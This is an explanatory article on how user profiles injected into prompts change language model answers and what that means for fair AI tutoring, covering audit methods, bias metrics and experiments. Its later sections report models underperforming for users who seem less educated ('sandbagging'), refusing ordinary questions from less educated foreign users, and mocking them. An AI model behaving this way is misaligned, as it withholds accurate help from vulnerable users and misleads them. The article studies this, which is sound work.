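# Whether user profiles in prompts change how language models answer, and what this means for equal treatment of students in AI tutoring

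## How facts about a user reach a language model

A large language model is a computer program that produces text piece by piece, with each piece depending on all the text before it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and so do the AI tutors that schools have begun to buy. Many of these products add facts about the user to the text the model receives, so that its answers fit the person. These facts can include a name, grade, first language, disability or interest, and sometimes race or family income. But such facts often also identify the user as a member of a group, and models learn from text that contains many common beliefs about groups. Two students with the same question and the same gap in their knowledge might therefore receive different teaching.

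### What the model receives

When a student sends a message to a tutoring program, the software assembles a longer document, called the prompt, and sends it to the language model. It assembles a new prompt for every answer. The prompt begins with the system prompt, which contains instructions and facts from a company or developer and is usually hidden from the user. In many products, a user profile comes next. This is a stored set of facts about the user, written by the user, a school or the system itself, and passages from past chats may accompany it. The conversation so far and the student's new message follow, though the order varies between products. In ordinary products, the model's parameters are the same for every student, so the model can get information about a particular student only from the prompt. Profile injection means placing all or part of a user profile in the prompt.

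In symbols, the model assigns a probability to every possible answer:

P(answer | system prompt, profile, conversation, message)

The baseline is the set of probabilities without the profile or any other cue about who the user is. The profile has an effect if the probabilities with it differ from the baseline. The expression does not distinguish facts that should affect the answer from facts that should not.

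The system prompt often has more than one author. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) describes a chain in which the model's developer writes a first layer, the company that builds an application adds a second, and the user's message ranks last when instructions conflict. In the paper's example, the application's layer asks for healthy recipes, so a user who asks what to cook gets a health-conscious suggestion without seeing the reason for it. Most parties in the chain see only their own contribution. Some providers also tell the model to keep its instructions secret. For example, a prompt that Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service suggested to developers described the rules as "confidential and permanent". Neumann and colleagues also found that the same demographic fact had different effects depending on whether it appeared in the system prompt or in the user's message.

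Published system prompts show only part of what a model is given. Anthropic's *System prompts* gives one version of Claude's core prompt, used in some chats with web search turned off. The programmer Simon Willison has pointed out that the published prompts leave out the descriptions of the tools Claude can use.

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, gives the wording that surrounded a user's profile in ChatGPT. The prompt began with a general system message, followed by a second system message containing the profile, and then the user's request. The second message stated that the profile appears in all the user's conversations and that "this means it is not relevant to 99% of requests". It instructed the model to consider quietly how closely the request relates to the profile, and to acknowledge the profile only where the relation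 is direct. Such an instruction limits open mention of the profile, but the profile stays in the prompt and can still shift the tone, the difficulty or the choice of examples. The user would then have no sign of the cause.

### A tutoring prompt, line by line

The following prompt is invented, but it has the parts that a tutoring product might combine.

| Line in the prompt | What the line states |
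|---|---|
| You are a patient mathematics tutor. Give hints before answers. | Instruction from the company |
| The student is in grade 6 and reads at a grade 4 level. | Need |
| Last week the student added fractions by adding tops and bottoms: 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. | Need |
| The student has dyslexia and is entitled to have text read aloud. | Identity and need |
| The student likes basketball. | Interest |
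| The student is a girl. | Identity |
| The student is Black. | Identity |
| The student's family has a low income. | Identity |
| How do I add 3/4 and 1/6? | The student's new message |

A tutor can use the lines that state needs to decide what to do differently. A student who made last week's mistake will probably answer 4/10 this time, so a good hint goes straight to the common denominator (9/12 + 2/12 = 11/12). The reading level is a reason to use short sentences. These changes are needs-based adaptation, which means changing teaching in response to what a student knows, asks for or is entitled to. The lines on gender, race and income contain no information about fractions, but a model could still use them, for example by setting an easier problem or moving the example to a babysitting job. That would be a stereotyped response, which is an answer that changes in line with a common belief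 about the user's group rather than with anything the user has shown.

Dyslexia can be described as a need, such as an entitlement to hear text read aloud, or only as a label, which is a category whose members differ a great deal. A student's first language is also hard to classify, because a child who speaks Spanish at home may or may not want help with English.

Every line in the table is an explicit cue, which states a fact about the user. An implicit cue, such as a name, a dialect or an earlier message, only suggests the fact. Students can supply implicit cues in what they type, so deleting the identity lines would not necessarily remove all information about their identity.

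### Where profiles come from

The simplest profile is one that users write themselves, so they know what is in it. ChatGPT has a field for custom instructions, where users describe themselves and how they want it to respond. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* describes a similar list for Gemini, with sample entries such as wanting vegetarian recipes or being an English teacher. Google does not offer that feature to users under 18.

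Memory features build the profile from past use and give users a less complete view of it. The autumn 2026 version of OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail among the possible sources. ChatGPT saves some memories at the user's request and others unprompted. A newer form of the feature replaces the list of separate items with a broader summary that the system keeps updating. Users can read and correct the summary, and a parent can manage some memory controls on a linked teenager's account. But OpenAI warns that the summary may leave out details, and that the sources displayed under an answer may not include every factor that shaped it. A teacher therefore cannot tell from a student's screen which facts the model received.

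In 2024, according to Eloundou and colleagues, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats, and the name was the most common single memory it stored. Its memory feature could save a name that the user had mentioned only in passing. With chat history turned on, ChatGPT may now use the account name as well.

Anthropic and Google set different limits on the personal information their models can use. Claude carries context from old chats into new ones, according to Anthropic's help pages, and users can view and edit what it remembers by topic. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* adds that the memory leaves out sensitive subjects such as health or beliefs unless the user turns them on. Google's Personal Intelligence, as described by Google in March 2026, can draw on Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube as well as past chats. It was open only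 to paying adults in the United States with personal accounts, which excluded anyone signed in through a school.

A long history won't fit in one prompt, so software has to select from it. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline to do this in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*. A routing step first checks whether the question calls for memory. If it does, the software turns the question and each stored conversation into lists of numbers, scores how closely the lists match, and puts the three best-matching conversations before the question. The profile is a separate block of ten attributes, including age, gender, economic status and health, so Wang and colleagues could test a model with the conversations, the profile, both or neither. OpenAI describes its selection only in general terms, as a search for relevant context when that is likely to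 improve a response. In any such design, the wording of a question helps determine which facts about the student accompany it, so a profile may affect the answer to one question and be left out of the prompt for another.

A model can also use facts that nobody recorded, since researchers have found that models guess identity from text. How much a conversation reveals depends on how people talk. In *Towards Natural Personalization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish four ways in which users reveal a preference, from most to least explicit: stating it directly, mentioning it in passing, hinting at it through metaphor, rhetorical question or emotion, and describing experiences over several sessions that reveal it only when combined. The models they tested followed preferences less well when users expressed them more implicitly. Guo and colleagues studied tastes and habits rather than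 race or gender, but the same gradation applies to any fact about a user, which is a reason not to assume that a hint affects a model as much as a plain statement.

### What school products store

Schools hold far more information about a student than a chat history does. The widest use of school records appears in the plans of PowerSchool, whose software many American schools use to keep them. In the launch announcement for the company's assistant, PowerBuddy, titled *Transforming Education with Responsible AI*, Shivani Stumpf listed what it would draw on: interests, grades, test scores, courses, attendance, behaviour, social and emotional needs, bus routes, and the Individualized Education Program (IEP), the document that sets out a disabled student's support in American schools. Several of these items are explicit needs. Others can work as implicit cues, since a bus route indicates a neighbourhood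 and a neighbourhood suggests an income. The announcement shows what the company planned, which may differ from what the product does today. *Schoology PowerBuddy for Learning*, a PowerSchool flyer from 2024, promises answers suited to the student's grade level, reading level and unspecified "other unique traits". PowerSchool does not disclose in either document which fields enter the prompt when a student asks a question.

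When a student opened Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the education non-profit Khan Academy, during an exercise, it originally received the problem on the screen but not the student's record on that exercise. Between October 2025 and April 2026, Khan Academy tested adding more information, almost all of it about the student's learning needs. The main measure was whether the student solved the next problem on the same skill without help. The gains were modest. A summary of recent right and wrong attempts raised that measure by 3.4% across 608,000 tutoring threads. Pointing out prerequisite skills that the student had not mastered, and offering a short review of them, raised it by 2.7% across 1.36 million threads. Adding the raw session log, in a data format that is hard to read, made no measurable difference. After the team rewrote the log as plain text and extended it to cover the previous 24 hours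 of work on the skill, a score for students' active engagement rose by about 5%. Because the team made both changes at once, it is unclear which one caused the increase.

Khan Academy's *New! Personalized AI Learning with Khanmigo Interests* describes an optional feature that infers a student's interests from past chats and uses them in later sessions. Students can edit or delete the list, and parents with a family account can view it. Khan Academy does not state in either post whether a student's name or grade also reaches the model.

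MagicSchool, which sells schools AI tools for teachers and students, keeps short student records. According to its *Notice of Magic School's Practices Relating to Children's Online Privacy*, a child who joins a teacher's room with a code gives only a first and last name. A child who signs in through the school's login also provides an email address, a grade level and a school ID. The company stores what students write in the product and rules out profiling except when strictly necessary for a service a school has requested. The notice does not state which stored fields go into a prompt.

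Teachers, however, can enter many details about a student by hand. According to Edutopia's *Using AI to Save Time and Reduce the Workload When Writing IEPs*, MagicSchool's tool for drafting IEPs asks the teacher for a grade level, a disability category such as autism, and a description of the student's behaviour. MagicSchool tells teachers and students not to upload personally identifying information, which protects the child's privacy but does little to prevent stereotyping. A prompt without the child's name can still include the word "autism", which is the detail most likely to prompt a stereotype.

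### Personalisation, bias and the two types of harm

Personalisation means adapting to an individual. Bias, in the sense that matters for equal treatment, means treating groups differently when group membership should not matter. The two are easy to tell apart in the invented prompt, which lists last week's error and race on separate lines, but harder to tell apart when a product uses group membership in place of information about the individual.

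Eloundou and colleagues set out both sides of that dispute for names. One view is that a chatbot should avoid differences based on a name's associations, because nobody can reliably infer gender or race from a name. The other is that adapting to the likely group raises the expected benefit to users. Suppose that 70% of students with a certain profile prefer short explanations. A tutor that shortens its explanations for all of them suits the 70% but serves the rest worse, though they did nothing to prompt the change. The argument from averages has some force when a product has no other information about a user, as with a new user's first message. It is weak in tutoring, because a single exercise can give the tutor better information about the student.

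Neumann and colleagues use a standard distinction between two kinds of harm that differences in answers can cause. Representational harm concerns how people are portrayed, as when an answer repeats or reinforces a stereotype about a group. A tutor does this if it gives girls word problems about shopping and boys word problems about rockets, even if the arithmetic is identical. Allocative harm occurs when groups receive unequal resources or when a service works less well for some of them. Giving one group fewer worked steps is an example, even if nothing in the answers is offensive.

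The evidence therefore has to answer three questions, and a yes to one does not settle the others.

Eloundou and colleagues looked for features, such as simpler language, that appear more often in answers to one group of users than to another. Such differences may be harmless or welcome, as when a student who likes basketball gets a problem about free throws.

A language model's answers may change with the user in ways that follow stereotypes. In one example, two users named Mary and John send the same request, and the model advises Mary to become a nurse and John to become a doctor. Both answers might be accurate and well written.

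Eloundou and colleagues compared the answers on qualities such as accuracy and clarity. A test for tutoring must also check whether answers are less useful or less demanding for one group of students than for another with the same need. An explanation can be correct, clear and kind but still too easy for the student. Khan Academy's figures cover its users as a whole, so they could show an average improvement even if the tutor got worse for some of them.

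## How the effect of a profile is measured

Researchers measure the effect of a profile with a paired test. They send a model the same request several times, changing only one fact about the user, and compare the answers. The comparison is complicated because a model can give different answers to an identical prompt, and because several common bias scores come out above zero even when the profile has no effect.

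### The paired test

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether stating a family's income changes how a tutor explains fractions. The test has five steps:

1. The researcher collects a set of requests, say 200 questions about fractions, and fixes the rest of the prompt, the model and its settings.
2. For each question, the researcher writes one version of the prompt per income group, plus a baseline version that does not mention income.
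3. The model answers every version several times.
4. A person or a program scores each answer, for example by counting worked steps, without knowing which version produced it.
5. The researcher subtracts the scores question by question, comparing each group with the baseline and the groups with each other, and averages the differences.

Some questions need more worked steps than others, and subtracting step counts within each question removes that variation. If low-income students get fewer steps than high-income students, the tutor may be giving low-income students less than usual or high-income students more. Comparing both groups with a baseline, the answer given without a profile, shows whose answers changed. Not every audit includes this baseline. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, compared every patient with a White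 man instead.

The design comes from field experiments on hiring. In a study published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers fictitious job applications under different names. Applications from an Emily or a Greg received 50% more callbacks than those from a Lakisha or a Jamal, according to Eloundou and colleagues. But a name can also suggest other things, such as social class or age. Young and Matthews therefore used at least two names for each group, to avoid mistaking the associations of a single name for an effect of race.

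The theory behind the test is counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. Under their definition, a decision about a person is fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. The definition relies on a causal model, in which changing the group also changes whatever group membership causes, such as the school a child attends. A paired test is narrower because it changes only the cue. If a tutor ignored the income line but gave harder work to students from expensive schools, a test that varied only the income line would not detect this. Eloundou and colleagues note that swapping names similarly cannot reveal unequal treatment that arises from differences in how groups write or what they ask about.

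Conversations are harder to test than single questions because a real user would reply differently if the model's first answer changed. Eloundou and colleagues therefore replayed only the first message of each chat. Studies of longer tutoring sessions use a second model to simulate the student.

### Why each version needs several samples

A language model normally chooses each piece of text at random, weighted by the probabilities it has calculated. Researchers can set the "temperature", which controls this randomness, to zero, so that the model always chooses the most likely piece. Even then, accuracy has varied by up to 15% between runs that should have been identical, according to work that Young and Matthews cite.

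Eloundou and colleagues illustrate how random variation can look like stereotyping with a user's request for projects in "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suppose ChatGPT picks each meaning half the time, whatever the user's name. In 25% of pairs, a woman will get education projects and a man engineering projects, which looks like a stereotype. In another 25%, the reverse will happen. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtract the reverse rate from the forward rate, which here gives zero. If women got education projects 60% of the time and men 40%, the forward rate would be 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% and the reverse rate 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. The net rate would be 20%, which equals the difference between 60% and 40%.

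Small wording changes can matter as much as the user's identity. When Eloundou and colleagues changed "5" projects to "some" projects, the responses to the two names no longer differed. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) separates the effect of wording from chance variation, using multiple-choice questions about stereotypes. Re-running the audit changed 0.52% of 1.19 million decisions, but reordering the answer options changed 38–73% of choices for some models. An audit therefore needs two controls, one that repeats the identical prompt and one that rewords it in ways that should not matter.

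The first control gives the noise floor, which is how often two runs of the same prompt produce different answers. *Instability Floors* (2026), a study of clinical AI agents, notes that answers for two groups will differ at this rate even if the cue has no effect. For a yes-or-no decision that a model answers "yes" with probability p, the floor is 2p(1 − p), which is 18% when p is 0.9 and 50% when p is 0.5. Ten runs of each case gave 45 pairs to compare, and the agent made the same choice every time in 75 of 96 combinations of case and decision. All the variation came from the other 21, so an average floor would be too high for most decisions and too low for the unstable ones.

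How much a model's answers vary between repeated runs depends on the model. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) excluded one model from its bias analysis because only 3.72% of its predictions stayed the same across repeated runs. For GPT-5.2, *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that variation between runs was 5 to 18 times smaller than variation between cues, so randomness could not explain the differences between cues.

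Sampling more answers to the same questions does not replace testing more questions. Young and Matthews ran 50 medical cases three times for each type of patient, which gave 150 pairs per comparison, but they treated the sample size as 50 because answers to the same case tend to be similar. Counting all 150 pairs as independent would have made the results look more certain than they were.

### Measures of a difference

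Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct, and the refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declines. Refusals can distort every other measure. In *LLMs are Biased Teachers*, Weissburg, Anand and colleagues (2024) asked models to choose or write explanations for students with a stated characteristic. One model, Llama 3.1 405B, refused over 90% of the choices for students described as black or Native American and under 20% for every other group. The study's bias scores exclude these refusals. A student who gets no explanation is worse served than one who gets an easy explanation, so a study should report refusals beside any score based on the remaining answers.

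A readability grade estimates the US school grade needed to read a text. The best-known formula is the Flesch–Kincaid grade level:

Grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

A passage with 100 words, 10 sentences and 130 syllables gets a grade of about 3.7. Weissburg and colleagues average this grade with two similar measures. The Gunning Fog index counts words of three or more syllables, and the Coleman–Liau index counts characters instead of syllables. The three measures were almost interchangeable in their data, with correlations above 0.96.

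The log-odds ratio shows which words a model uses more often for one group than for another. The odds of a word are the number of times it appears divided by the number of other words, and the log-odds ratio is the logarithm of one group's odds divided by the other's. If "shopping" appears 30 times in 10,000 words written for girls and 10 times in 10,000 words written for boys, the log-odds ratio is about 1.1. If it appeared only three times for girls and once for boys, the ratio would be about the same, but the margin of error would be more than three times as large, so a ranking of words needs an adjustment for rare ones.

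Cohen's d expresses a gap between two averages relative to how much the answers vary:

d = (average for group A − average for group B) ÷ standard deviation of the answers

Cohen's d is an effect size: it measures how large the difference between two groups is relative to how much individual results vary. If explanations for two groups differ by half a grade on average, and individual explanations typically lie about two grades from the average, d is 0.25. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but these labels come from psychology and do not show whether a gap affects learning. A significance test measures how surprising the data would be if there were no difference, so with enough answers, even a d of 0.02 can pass one.

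The rank-biserial correlation, r, uses only the order of the differences. Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues (2026), in *EduFair-Bench*, use it to compare tutoring conversations that differ only in what the tutor knows about the student. They subtract one group's score from the other's for each question, rank the differences by size while ignoring their signs, and add up the ranks of the positive differences (W+) and of the negative ones (W−):

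r = (W+ − W−) ÷ (W+ + W−)

For differences of +3, −1, +2 and +4, W+ is 9 and W− is 1, so r is 0.8. An r of 1 means that group A scored higher in every pair, however slightly. For example, a tutor that wrote one extra word to boys in every conversation would have an r of 1 for length. The measure therefore reflects how consistent a difference is more than how large it is. Zhao and colleagues treat an r of 0.10 or more in either direction as practically meaningful, but a student might not notice a difference that meets this threshold.

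### Mean Absolute Bias and Maximum Difference Bias

Weissburg and colleagues introduced two scores that cover several groups at once. Each group first gets an average, which is either the difficulty of the explanations the model chose for it or the readability grade of those it wrote. They then standardise the averages:

Z = (the group's average − the mean of all the groups' averages) ÷ standard deviation of the groups' averages

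Mean Absolute Bias (MAB) is the average absolute value of Z. Maximum Difference Bias (MDB) is the largest value of Z minus the smallest. The following invented example applies both scores to readability grades from two tutors.

| | Tutor A | Tutor B |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 9 | 10.00 |
| Middle income | 10 | 10.01 |
| High income | 12 | 10.03 |
| Standard deviation of the three averages | 1.25 | 0.0125 |
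| Z for low, middle and high income | −1.07, −0.27, 1.34 | −1.07, −0.27, 1.34 |
| MAB | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| MDB | 2.41 | 2.41 |
| Gap between high and low income | 3 grades | 0.03 grades |

A tutor that writes for high-income students three grade levels above the level it uses for low-income students can get the same MAB and MDB scores as a tutor that treats the groups almost identically, because the formula divides the gaps between groups by a standard deviation that grows and shrinks with them. If the group averages are all equal, the scores are undefined. Otherwise, with three groups, MAB always lies between 0.82 and 0.94 and MDB between 2.12 and 2.45. With two groups, MAB is always exactly 1 and MDB is always exactly 2.

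Dividing by the variation among individual answers, as Cohen's d does, would avoid the problem. Weissburg and colleagues may have done this in their calculations, but their printed formula uses the standard deviation across the groups. *Compounding Disadvantage* (Gupta, Patil and colleagues, 2026) describes the same standardisation but reports some MDB values in grade levels, even though a standardised score has no unit. The plain gap between group averages, in grades or difficulty levels, is safer for comparing studies than either score.

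### Why unsigned scores are above zero by chance

MAB and an average of absolute r values both ignore the direction of a difference, which biases them upward. Even if a tutor treats two groups identically, one group's average will still be slightly higher in any finite sample. Over many samples, signed differences average out to about zero because each group is ahead about half the time, but unsigned differences are all positive, so their average stays above zero.

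Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, proved this for several common scores, including the average unsigned distance between the groups' results and their overall mean. For the variance between groups, they could state the excess exactly:

Expected measured variance = true variance + average sampling variance of the groups' results

The excess is largest when some groups are small. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data, does not remove it, because the resampling adds its own noise. When Lum and colleagues corrected for both sources of noise in a real income dataset, disparities that had seemed statistically significant no longer were.

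The chance level of the rank-biserial correlation r, meaning the average |r| when there is no real effect, is about 0.92 ÷ √n for n ranks without ties. Without a real effect, each rank is equally likely to count as positive or negative, so the sum of the signed ranks has a variance of 1² + 2² + … + n², or n(n + 1)(2n + 1) ÷ 6. Dividing the square root of this variance by the sum of all the ranks, n(n + 1) ÷ 2, gives a standard deviation for r of about 1.15 ÷ √n. The average absolute value of a bell-shaped variable centred on zero is about 0.8 of its standard deviation, which gives 0.92 ÷ √n.

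| Pairs | Average unsigned r with no real effect | Chance that a single r reaches 0.10 in either direction |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.13 | 54% |
| 150 | 0.075 | 29% |
| 272 | 0.056 | 15% |
| 500 | 0.041 | 5% |
| 907 | 0.031 | 1% |

Every row except the first uses a question count from Zhao and colleagues' study. Most of their tutors answered 907 questions in mathematics and 500 each in physics and chemistry, but GPT-5-mini answered only 272, 150 and 150 to save money. In the two sciences, an average |r| of 0.075 for GPT-5-mini is therefore what a tutor that treated all profiles the same would produce. Averaging over several measures makes the figure less variable but does not lower this baseline.

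Ties between paired conversations raise the floor further. Many of the underlying scores are yes-or-no labels, so both conversations in a pair often get the same score. If only 100 of 500 pairs differ, the floor roughly doubles. Two of the measures apply only when the student has made a mistake, which can leave fewer usable pairs.

The confidence intervals in the appendix of *EduFair-Bench* do not behave like bootstrap intervals. Their half-width follows a fixed rule, 0.10 + 0.4|r|, up to a limit of 0.28. An r of 0.110 therefore has practically the same interval, from −0.03 to 0.25, for DeepSeek's 907 mathematics questions as for GPT-5-mini's 272, although bootstrap intervals would usually be narrower with more data. Zhao and colleagues record a fairness violation whenever an interval excludes zero, so those verdicts need to be recalculated from the raw scores.

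### Correcting for many comparisons

Researchers usually call a result significant if a difference that large would arise less than 5% of the time without a real effect. Young and Matthews made 1,386 comparisons in the larger of their two studies, so at that threshold they could expect about 69 to be significant by chance even if no model treated any group differently.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. With ten comparisons, each result must meet a threshold of 0.5% instead of 5%. The Holm correction is less strict. It tests the strongest result at 5% ÷ 10, the next at 5% ÷ 9 and so on, and stops at the first failure. Both corrections limit the chance of even one false alarm. False discovery rate methods instead limit the expected share of false alarms among the results declared significant, which suits large surveys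 better.

Whether and how a study corrects for multiple comparisons affects its conclusions. None of Young and Matthews's 1,386 comparisons was significant after a false discovery correction. When Gupta and colleagues applied one, most differences by caste and race lost significance, but those by income did not. Zhao and colleagues corrected only within comparisons that involved more than two groups, such as the three income levels. Their main tables contain 300 values of r (five tutors, three subjects, four characteristics and five measures), so a 5% threshold would produce around 15 false positives if the profiles had no effect.

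Correcting for multiple comparisons also makes real effects easier to miss. For the smaller set of six cases in Young and Matthews's audit, the lowest possible p-value was 0.031, so no result could be significant after correction for seven comparisons. A finding of "no significant difference" is informative only if the study could have detected a difference large enough to matter. Young and Matthews calculated the smallest difference each test could reliably detect, and also tested whether the groups were equal within a stated margin. They could rule out differences of more than one point on a ten-point pain scale, but in their first study they could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points in decisions to give strong opioids.

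### How reliable LLM judges are

Many studies use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's answers, because the usefulness of a hint is harder to measure automatically than its word count. The judge can also be biased, including about the groups being compared.

Eloundou and colleagues first gave their judge the group that had received each answer. It labelled nearly any difference a harmful stereotype, and often did so again after they swapped the groups, which is a contradiction. They then hid the groups and had the judge identify which answer would match the stereotype for which group. They also showed each pair in both orders, since a judge may favour the first answer. These changes reduced the false alarms. The revised judge agreed closely with human raters on gender stereotypes but less closely on racial ones, so its figures for race deserve less confidence.

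Zhao and colleagues checked their judge against three researchers on 180 tutor turns from 18 conversations. Agreement ranged from 0.79 to 1.00, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. It was lowest on two measures central to teaching: whether the tutor breaks a problem into steps and whether the student has something specific to do next. In a worked example, the judge gave the tutor credit for questions that the tutor had answered itself in the same turn.

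Zhao and colleagues argue that this error raises the scores of both groups equally and so cannot create a gap, but that is true only if tutors answer their own questions equally often with both groups. If a tutor did so mainly with immigrant students, the judge would give those turns undeserved credit, and a real difference would shrink or disappear in the results. To rule this out, researchers would have to measure the judge's errors separately for each group.

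### Why readability is a weak stand-in for teaching quality

Readability grades are easy to compute, repeatable and don't depend on a judge's opinions. They also capture some of the ways a model adjusts its answers to an audience. When Weissburg and colleagues asked for explanations for a child, a teenager, a college student, a graduate student and an expert, the average grades rose in that order, from about 7 to about 20.

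But the formulas count only surface features. Joining the ten sentences of the 100-word passage above into five, without changing a word, raises its Flesch–Kincaid grade from about 3.7 to 7.6, though the ideas are no harder. The link between score and difficulty is even weaker in mathematics, as Weissburg and colleagues acknowledge, because a short sentence can contain a difficult argument.

Readability scores don't measure whether an explanation is correct or complete, as an example from Gupta and colleagues shows. They asked a model to explain the same circuit problem to two students with opposite profiles. The explanation for the privileged student had a readability grade of 18.66, and the one for the disadvantaged student had a grade of 8.42. The more complex explanation made a physics mistake. It subtracted the lamp's 100 volts from the supply's 200 to get 100 volts across the capacitor,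 but these voltages peak at different moments, and the correct figure is about 173. The simpler explanation spent much of its limited length on definitions and didn't get as far into the solution. The disadvantaged student may well have been worse served, but the reason would be the missing steps, not the lower readability grade.

An explanation at a lower reading grade level can also be needs-based adaptation for a weak reader, provided that the mathematics stays as demanding. To tell support from lowered expectations, researchers need to check separately whether the explanation is correct and complete and how much thinking it leaves to the student. Khan Academy used a more direct measure of learning, which is whether the student can then solve a new problem alone. This measure requires real students, however. Zhao and colleagues chose simulated students partly because a test designed to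 expose biased teaching could harm the children who receive it.

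## Experiments on general-purpose assistants

Most experiments on user profiles have tested general-purpose assistants rather than tutors. Profiles do change the assistants' answers, but how much depends heavily on the task. On questions with one right answer, a profile usually lowers accuracy by a few percentage points or not at all, although the drop reached 26 points for one type of user. On requests for advice or an opinion, a profile can change much of the content.

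### Questions with one right answer

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues reported that some language models answered less accurately when the user seemed less educated. They placed a short biography of a "very educated" or "very uneducated" user before questions from TruthfulQA, a set that targets common misconceptions. They called the behaviour "sandbagging", meaning that a model performs worse for a user who seems unable to check the answer. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026) write in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* that Perez and colleagues tested no publicly available models and reported no baseline, so their result did not show which group's answers had changed.

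Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024) tried to reproduce the effect in June 2024 and failed. In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, they gave similar biographies to six newer models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. Accuracy fell by about 1% with either biography, which was not significant, and was 0.1% higher for the uneducated user than for the educated one. But the 750 questions came from five sets that test reasoning and knowledge, not from TruthfulQA. A model that tends to go along with a user's likely misconceptions has little chance to do so on an arithmetic problem. The models could also write out their reasoning before giving a final answer, which may have reduced the biography's influence.

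Poole-Dayan and colleagues also used TruthfulQA and added SciQ, a set of science exam questions. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the much smaller Llama 3 8B on 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and 1,000 from SciQ. They placed the biography just before the question and used the system prompt to instruct the model to reply only with one of the answer choices. They ran every version, including a baseline with no biography, four times. In one comparison, they varied only education and country, keeping the hobbies and other details identical and the wording very similar. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

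| Model and question set | No biography | US, more educated | Iran, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 80.4 | 79.1 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 77.4 | 74.1 | 66.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 94.8 | 91.7 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 48.4 | 45.7 | 50.1 |
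| Llama 3 8B, SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 77.0 | 74.3 | 66.0 |

On the science questions, Claude 3 Opus's accuracy fell by 3.9 points for the less educated American and 0.8 for the educated Iranian. For the less educated Iranian it fell by 26.3 points, far more than the other two losses combined. GPT-4 showed no significant differences in this comparison, but with a second set of less educated biographies, its accuracy on SciQ fell by two to three points for users from the US, Iran and China.

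Llama 3 followed a different pattern. Its accuracy on science questions fell for all four users, and fell further for the educated American than for the less educated one. Every biography raised its TruthfulQA score.

The wording of a biography could matter more than the group it described. GPT-4 wrote most of the biographies, but for one experiment Poole-Dayan and colleagues adapted real ones that PhD students had posted on university websites. Llama 3 answered 67.4% of the science questions correctly for the educated American in the table, and 89% to 90% for the educated Americans in the adapted biographies. This gap of about 22 points is twice Llama 3's largest gap between education levels in the table. Claude's accuracy fell for less educated Iranians with both sets of biographies, but it was 69% with one set and about 80% with the other. The direction of an effect is therefore more reliable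 than its size when only one or two texts represent a group.

All three models were also significantly less accurate on TruthfulQA for non-native speakers than at baseline, and the less educated non-native speaker fared worst overall. The researchers had asked GPT-4 for a person who "speaks poor English", so these biographies may exaggerate how non-native speakers write. Claude was also less accurate on average when only the user's name changed from a man's to a woman's. For educated users, its TruthfulQA score averaged 79.5% with men's names and 77.4% with women's.

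### Refusals and condescension

Part of Claude's lower accuracy came from refusals, which were scored as incorrect. Claude 3 Opus refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% at baseline and between 3.0% and 3.8% for the other groups. GPT-4 refused fewer than 0.2% of questions from any group, and Llama 3 fewer than 2%.

In many cases, Claude told a less educated user that it could not answer confidently given the background they had shared, but answered the same question correctly for an educated user or when given no biography. For less educated users from Iran or Russia, it also withheld answers on subjects such as nuclear power, anatomy, women's health and the September 11 attacks. Claude could have refused to answer a student's question about reproductive organs for a biology class but answered the same question from a classmate.

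Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals and judged 43.7% of Claude's replies to less educated users to be condescending, patronising or mocking, compared with under 1% for educated users and for the other two models. Some of these replies imitated broken English or a rural American accent. Average accuracy would not reveal this harm, because a mocking reply and a polite refusal receive the same score.

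### Separating the user's group from the extra text

A profile both lengthens the prompt and identifies the user, and either change might lower accuracy. *The Personalization Trap* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence on which matters more. The researchers gave 15 models a standard test of how well people recognise others' emotions. One question asks what Kevin is most likely to feel when he learns unexpectedly that he will be promoted. The correct answer is joy, whoever is asking. To keep only questions with the same answer for every user, the researchers removed nine of the 42 because human raters thought a person's background might reasonably change the answer.

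The researchers wrote an advantaged and a disadvantaged version of 30 profiles and placed them in the system prompt. For example, one historian holds an endowed chair at an Ivy League university in the advantaged version. In the disadvantaged version, she teaches at three community colleges and sells blood plasma to pay for library loans. Scores changed significantly in 11 of the 15 models and fell in nearly all of those 11. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six models.

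| Model | No profile | Advantaged | Disadvantaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9 | 80.1 | 77.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.9 | 83.3 | 82.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9 | 81.6 | 76.6 |
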